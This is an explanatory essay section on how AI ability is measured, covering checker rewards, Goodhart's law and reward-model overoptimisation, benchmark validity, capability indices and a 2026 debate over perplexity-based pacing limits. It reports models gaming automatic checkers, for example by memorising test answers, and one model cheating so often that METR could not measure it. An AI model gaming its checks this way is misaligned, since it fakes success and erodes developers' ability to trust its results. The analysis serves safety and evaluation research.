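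### Rewards from automatic checkers

Developers don't need a judge when a program can check the model's work. The program rewards the model if its final answer matches the known one or its code passes tests. These rewards drove much of models' progress in mathematics and programming after 2024. They are cheap, don't depend on anyone's taste, and can go to a solution that no person would have thought of.

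A checker sees only what it tests for. If a program should sort any list but the checker tries just five, a model can earn the reward by storing the five answers. This matters more as tasks get harder. Suppose 1% of wrong solutions slip past the checker:

| Share of attempts that are right | Share of rewards that go to wrong solutions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

On the hardest tasks, the same checker mostly trains the model to exploit gaps in it. Leading models do find such gaps. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for it. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic has thousands of practice environments with rewards of this kind, and evidence suggests that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents.

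### Choosing a proxy: Dettmers and code search

A developer can sometimes measure how good a proxy is before training on it. Dettmers and his colleagues wanted small open-weight models to fix bugs, as measured by SWE-bench, the collection of real software problems. Real bug reports were too scarce and awkward to train on in bulk. An agent can't fix a bug that it can't find, so the team looked for a practice task that would teach searching. They tested candidate tasks as follows:

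1. Take several existing models of differing ability.
2. Score each of them on the candidate task and on SWE-bench.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores, and prefer tasks for which it is close to 1.

In the best task, a language model writes a summary of one function, a small unit of a program, and the model in training has to find that function among all the code. The answer is always known because the team's software picked the function. Scores on this task correlated almost perfectly with scores on SWE-bench. After training on just 500 examples, models with 8 billion parameters could search code almost as well as the leading models, and the team got its first state-of-the-art result.

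The models learned only how to search from the 500 examples. Editing code requires precision, and to learn it they needed many more examples with many different bugs. Training the two skills separately took as many resources as training on the whole job and produced only slightly better results, so the team stopped training them separately.

This is a limit of the method itself, because training on search alone breaks the link between searching and editing that produced the correlation. Also, with only five models, a measured correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true one as low as 0.42.

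The team's later proxies were cruder. To avoid the cost of running tests, they accepted a training example if the model's changes to the code overlapped with the expected changes by half. Eventually they gave a model correct code, told it there was a bug somewhere beyond a randomly chosen function, and trained on the improvements it made while looking. Dettmers's agents still did well, probably because the team judged the finished agents on real bug fixes. Cheap proxies like these also reduce the fixed cost *F* and let a small team compete.

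### Goodhart's law as a curve

Hosu's person with an IQ of 300 is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a proxy tends to stop measuring what it stands for once someone optimises it hard. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. It trained smaller reward models to imitate this model's judgements, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones while tracking both their scores and the large model's score, called the gold reward. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

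The curve depends on how far optimisation has moved the language model from where it started. Gao and colleagues measured this distance, *d*, as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much likelier the new model is than the old one to write what it writes. They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The gold reward then follows

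*R* = *d*(α − β*d*).

For reinforcement learning the formula is

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

α reflects how well the proxy works at the start and β how quickly it goes wrong, and both vary by method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The squared distance for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so one can calculate the reward for any number of answers. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

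| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |

With these values, choosing from ten answers gives over 70% of the possible gain. Choosing from ten thousand instead of one thousand loses about 2% of that gain, and choosing from a billion loses most of it. Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and this worked much like stopping optimisation earlier.

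Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere and only partial remedies. Rafailov and colleagues reported it in 2024 for methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In 2023, Coste and colleagues combined several reward models and trusted the more pessimistic ones, which almost eliminated the decline for best-of-*n*. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that combining reward models helps less when they all share a mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough, a model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward without becoming any better than the original, even under the usual penalty.

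So Hosu was right that no fixed test can serve as a target indefinitely. But a developer can optimise for a test until it has yielded most of its benefit, then stop and build a better proxy for the next round. Goodhart's law therefore adds a recurring expense to AI development, which depends on the cost of checking the work.

### Where checking is cheap, and where only outcomes tell

Results are easiest to check in formal mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing such proofs. No person could have read it all, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, also came with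 a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. The share of time spent on checking, *v* in the earlier formula for the longest task worth giving to an agent, is close to zero. A developer can also use the checker as a training reward with little risk from Goodhart's law, because a false proof almost never passes.

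In medicine, researchers may have to wait years to measure how well AI performs. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. To calculate those percentages, the researchers had to count the cancers that screening had missed, so they waited to see how many were diagnosed before the next screening. These missed cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

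A rough calculation shows why even 106,000 women were too few. If two women in 1,000 develop such a cancer, each half of the trial would have about 106 cases, and chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 15. A real reduction of 12% would be 13 cases. The researchers would have needed about a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The trial supports much of what Hosu said about real-world testing. But people did provide the resources, because the system had done well on past scans, radiologists stayed in charge, and the trial itself offered a benefit, with interim results showing a 44% cut in the work of reading scans. Testing is also a fixed cost, like training. If a trial cost $50 million and the system went on to read 50 million scans, testing would add $1 to each. Testing costs more per use for products that change every few months, if each new version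 needs another trial.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim?

Developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, as a measure between the training signal and the final outcome. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, was the standard benchmark for years. Understanding AI reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Developers have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%.

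Near the top of such a scale, a small gain in score can mean a large proportional drop in mistakes. If a model loses the mark on every flawed question, GPT-4 made about 7.1 real mistakes per 100 questions and GPT-4.1 made about 3.3. The number of real mistakes fell by more than half, while the score rose by less than four points. A higher score usually means a better model, but the size of the difference is a poor guide to how much better it is.

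Small gaps between scores may also be due to luck. On 100 questions, scores of 80% and 85% differ by less than the typical error in the comparison. Yet when 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), they found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, but didn't define it clearly.

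A low benchmark score sometimes has little to do with the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. When Dettmers started on coding agents in 2024, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters solved about 0% of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, in large part because it miscopied function names, so its commands failed. Software that matched each garbled name to the nearest real one raised the score to 7%. Ensuring that every command had its closing tag raised it to 14%, and further fixes raised it to 24%, just below GPT-4o's 25%.

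METR's time horizon has a similar problem. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a LessWrong post, argues that METR's short tasks tend to be easy and need little special knowledge, while the long ones are mostly difficult programming. A model's horizon therefore depends on its knowledge and skill as well as its ability to keep going, so it doesn't show whether the model can do a long but simple job, such as reconciling a year of invoices.

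### One score from many benchmarks

Composite indices try to get round the limits of any single test. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has one capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*, which is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

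1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. For example, with a slope of 1, a model with a capability of 2 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 12% on one of difficulty 4. If its capability rises to 3, it should score 88% and 27%. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one put the two on the same scale. The index is therefore open-ended, unlike IQ or the ARC puzzles, and can keep rising after models reach the maximum score on the old benchmark.

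The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI put the leading models' yearly gain at about 0.6 units on one scale, while the published index uses another, on which models score well above 100. Comparisons over time are more informative. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration starting around April 2024. That was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

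A single score is accurate only if abilities rise together, as the common factor in language models assumed. The score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the subject, few results link the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. An index built from exams and coding problems also can't show whether a model would be good at work that no benchmark covers.

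### Perplexity as a yardstick

Late in 2026, the leading laboratories argued in public about which number to use in limits meant to slow AI down. The argument depended on how well anyone can measure a model's ability. On 22 November, Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed perplexity as a common measure and published the company's own figures. He suggested that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, backed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they named neither a first limit nor anyone to check compliance.

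*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from OpenAI that they had not seen in training. The paper fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall of 0.022 means that the model gives the right token about 2% more probability on average, and a fall of 0.156 means about 17% more.

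Jared Kaplan, who worked on the early scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He too published his company's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

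His main objection is that loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

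Reinforcement learning raised the scores of OpenAI's models from 127 to 149 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.027 lower than GPT-4o's, a drop that would have taken more than a year at the old rate, but its score was only 10 points higher. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

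In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would fail to prevent, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A limit would therefore at most halve the pace of progress, with a margin of error from 35% to 75% of the original pace. Ivanov doubts that this figure applies directly to closed laboratories, because they would put more effort into other ways of improving their models if a limit made pre-training useless as a way to compete.

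Kaplan also objects to a limit on loss because he expects it to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended.

Kaplan also objects that companies could easily make their loss look worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, except that a company under a limit wants a bad score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives some real text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. A subtler trick would be to give one token in a thousand a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which would raise the model's average loss by 0.23, more than eight times the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Auditors could catch crude tricks, but it may be unclear what counts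 as cheating when a company has an honest reason to change its training method.

Even without cheating, losses from different companies are hard to compare, because the average loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose a text has a total loss of 1,000. A model that splits it into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 1, while one that splits it into 800 longer tokens has an average of 1.25, although both predict the text equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its curve might not correct for this. Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape came from how OpenAI measured it, partly because newer models train on more code and the test consists of code. Ivanov got much the same result with web text as with code, which suggests that the choice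 of text matters little, at least for open-weight models.

Composite indices show no jump in early 2026 to match the one in perplexity. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from METR researchers that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that most benchmarks don't limit output length. A model with a mediocre loss can then make up for it by reasoning at length. If so, a lower loss might partly mean that a model needs fewer tokens for the same result, which would make its work cheaper for an employer even if its benchmark score stayed the same.

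Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity as a starting point that others could amend, though they would also like to restrict progress in algorithms. Training computation, which European law uses as its threshold, is not a safe substitute for these measures. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, far below outside estimates.

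Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Developers can forecast the next model's loss fairly well, but they still have to test the model on accounts or legal briefs to learn whether customers would pay for the work.
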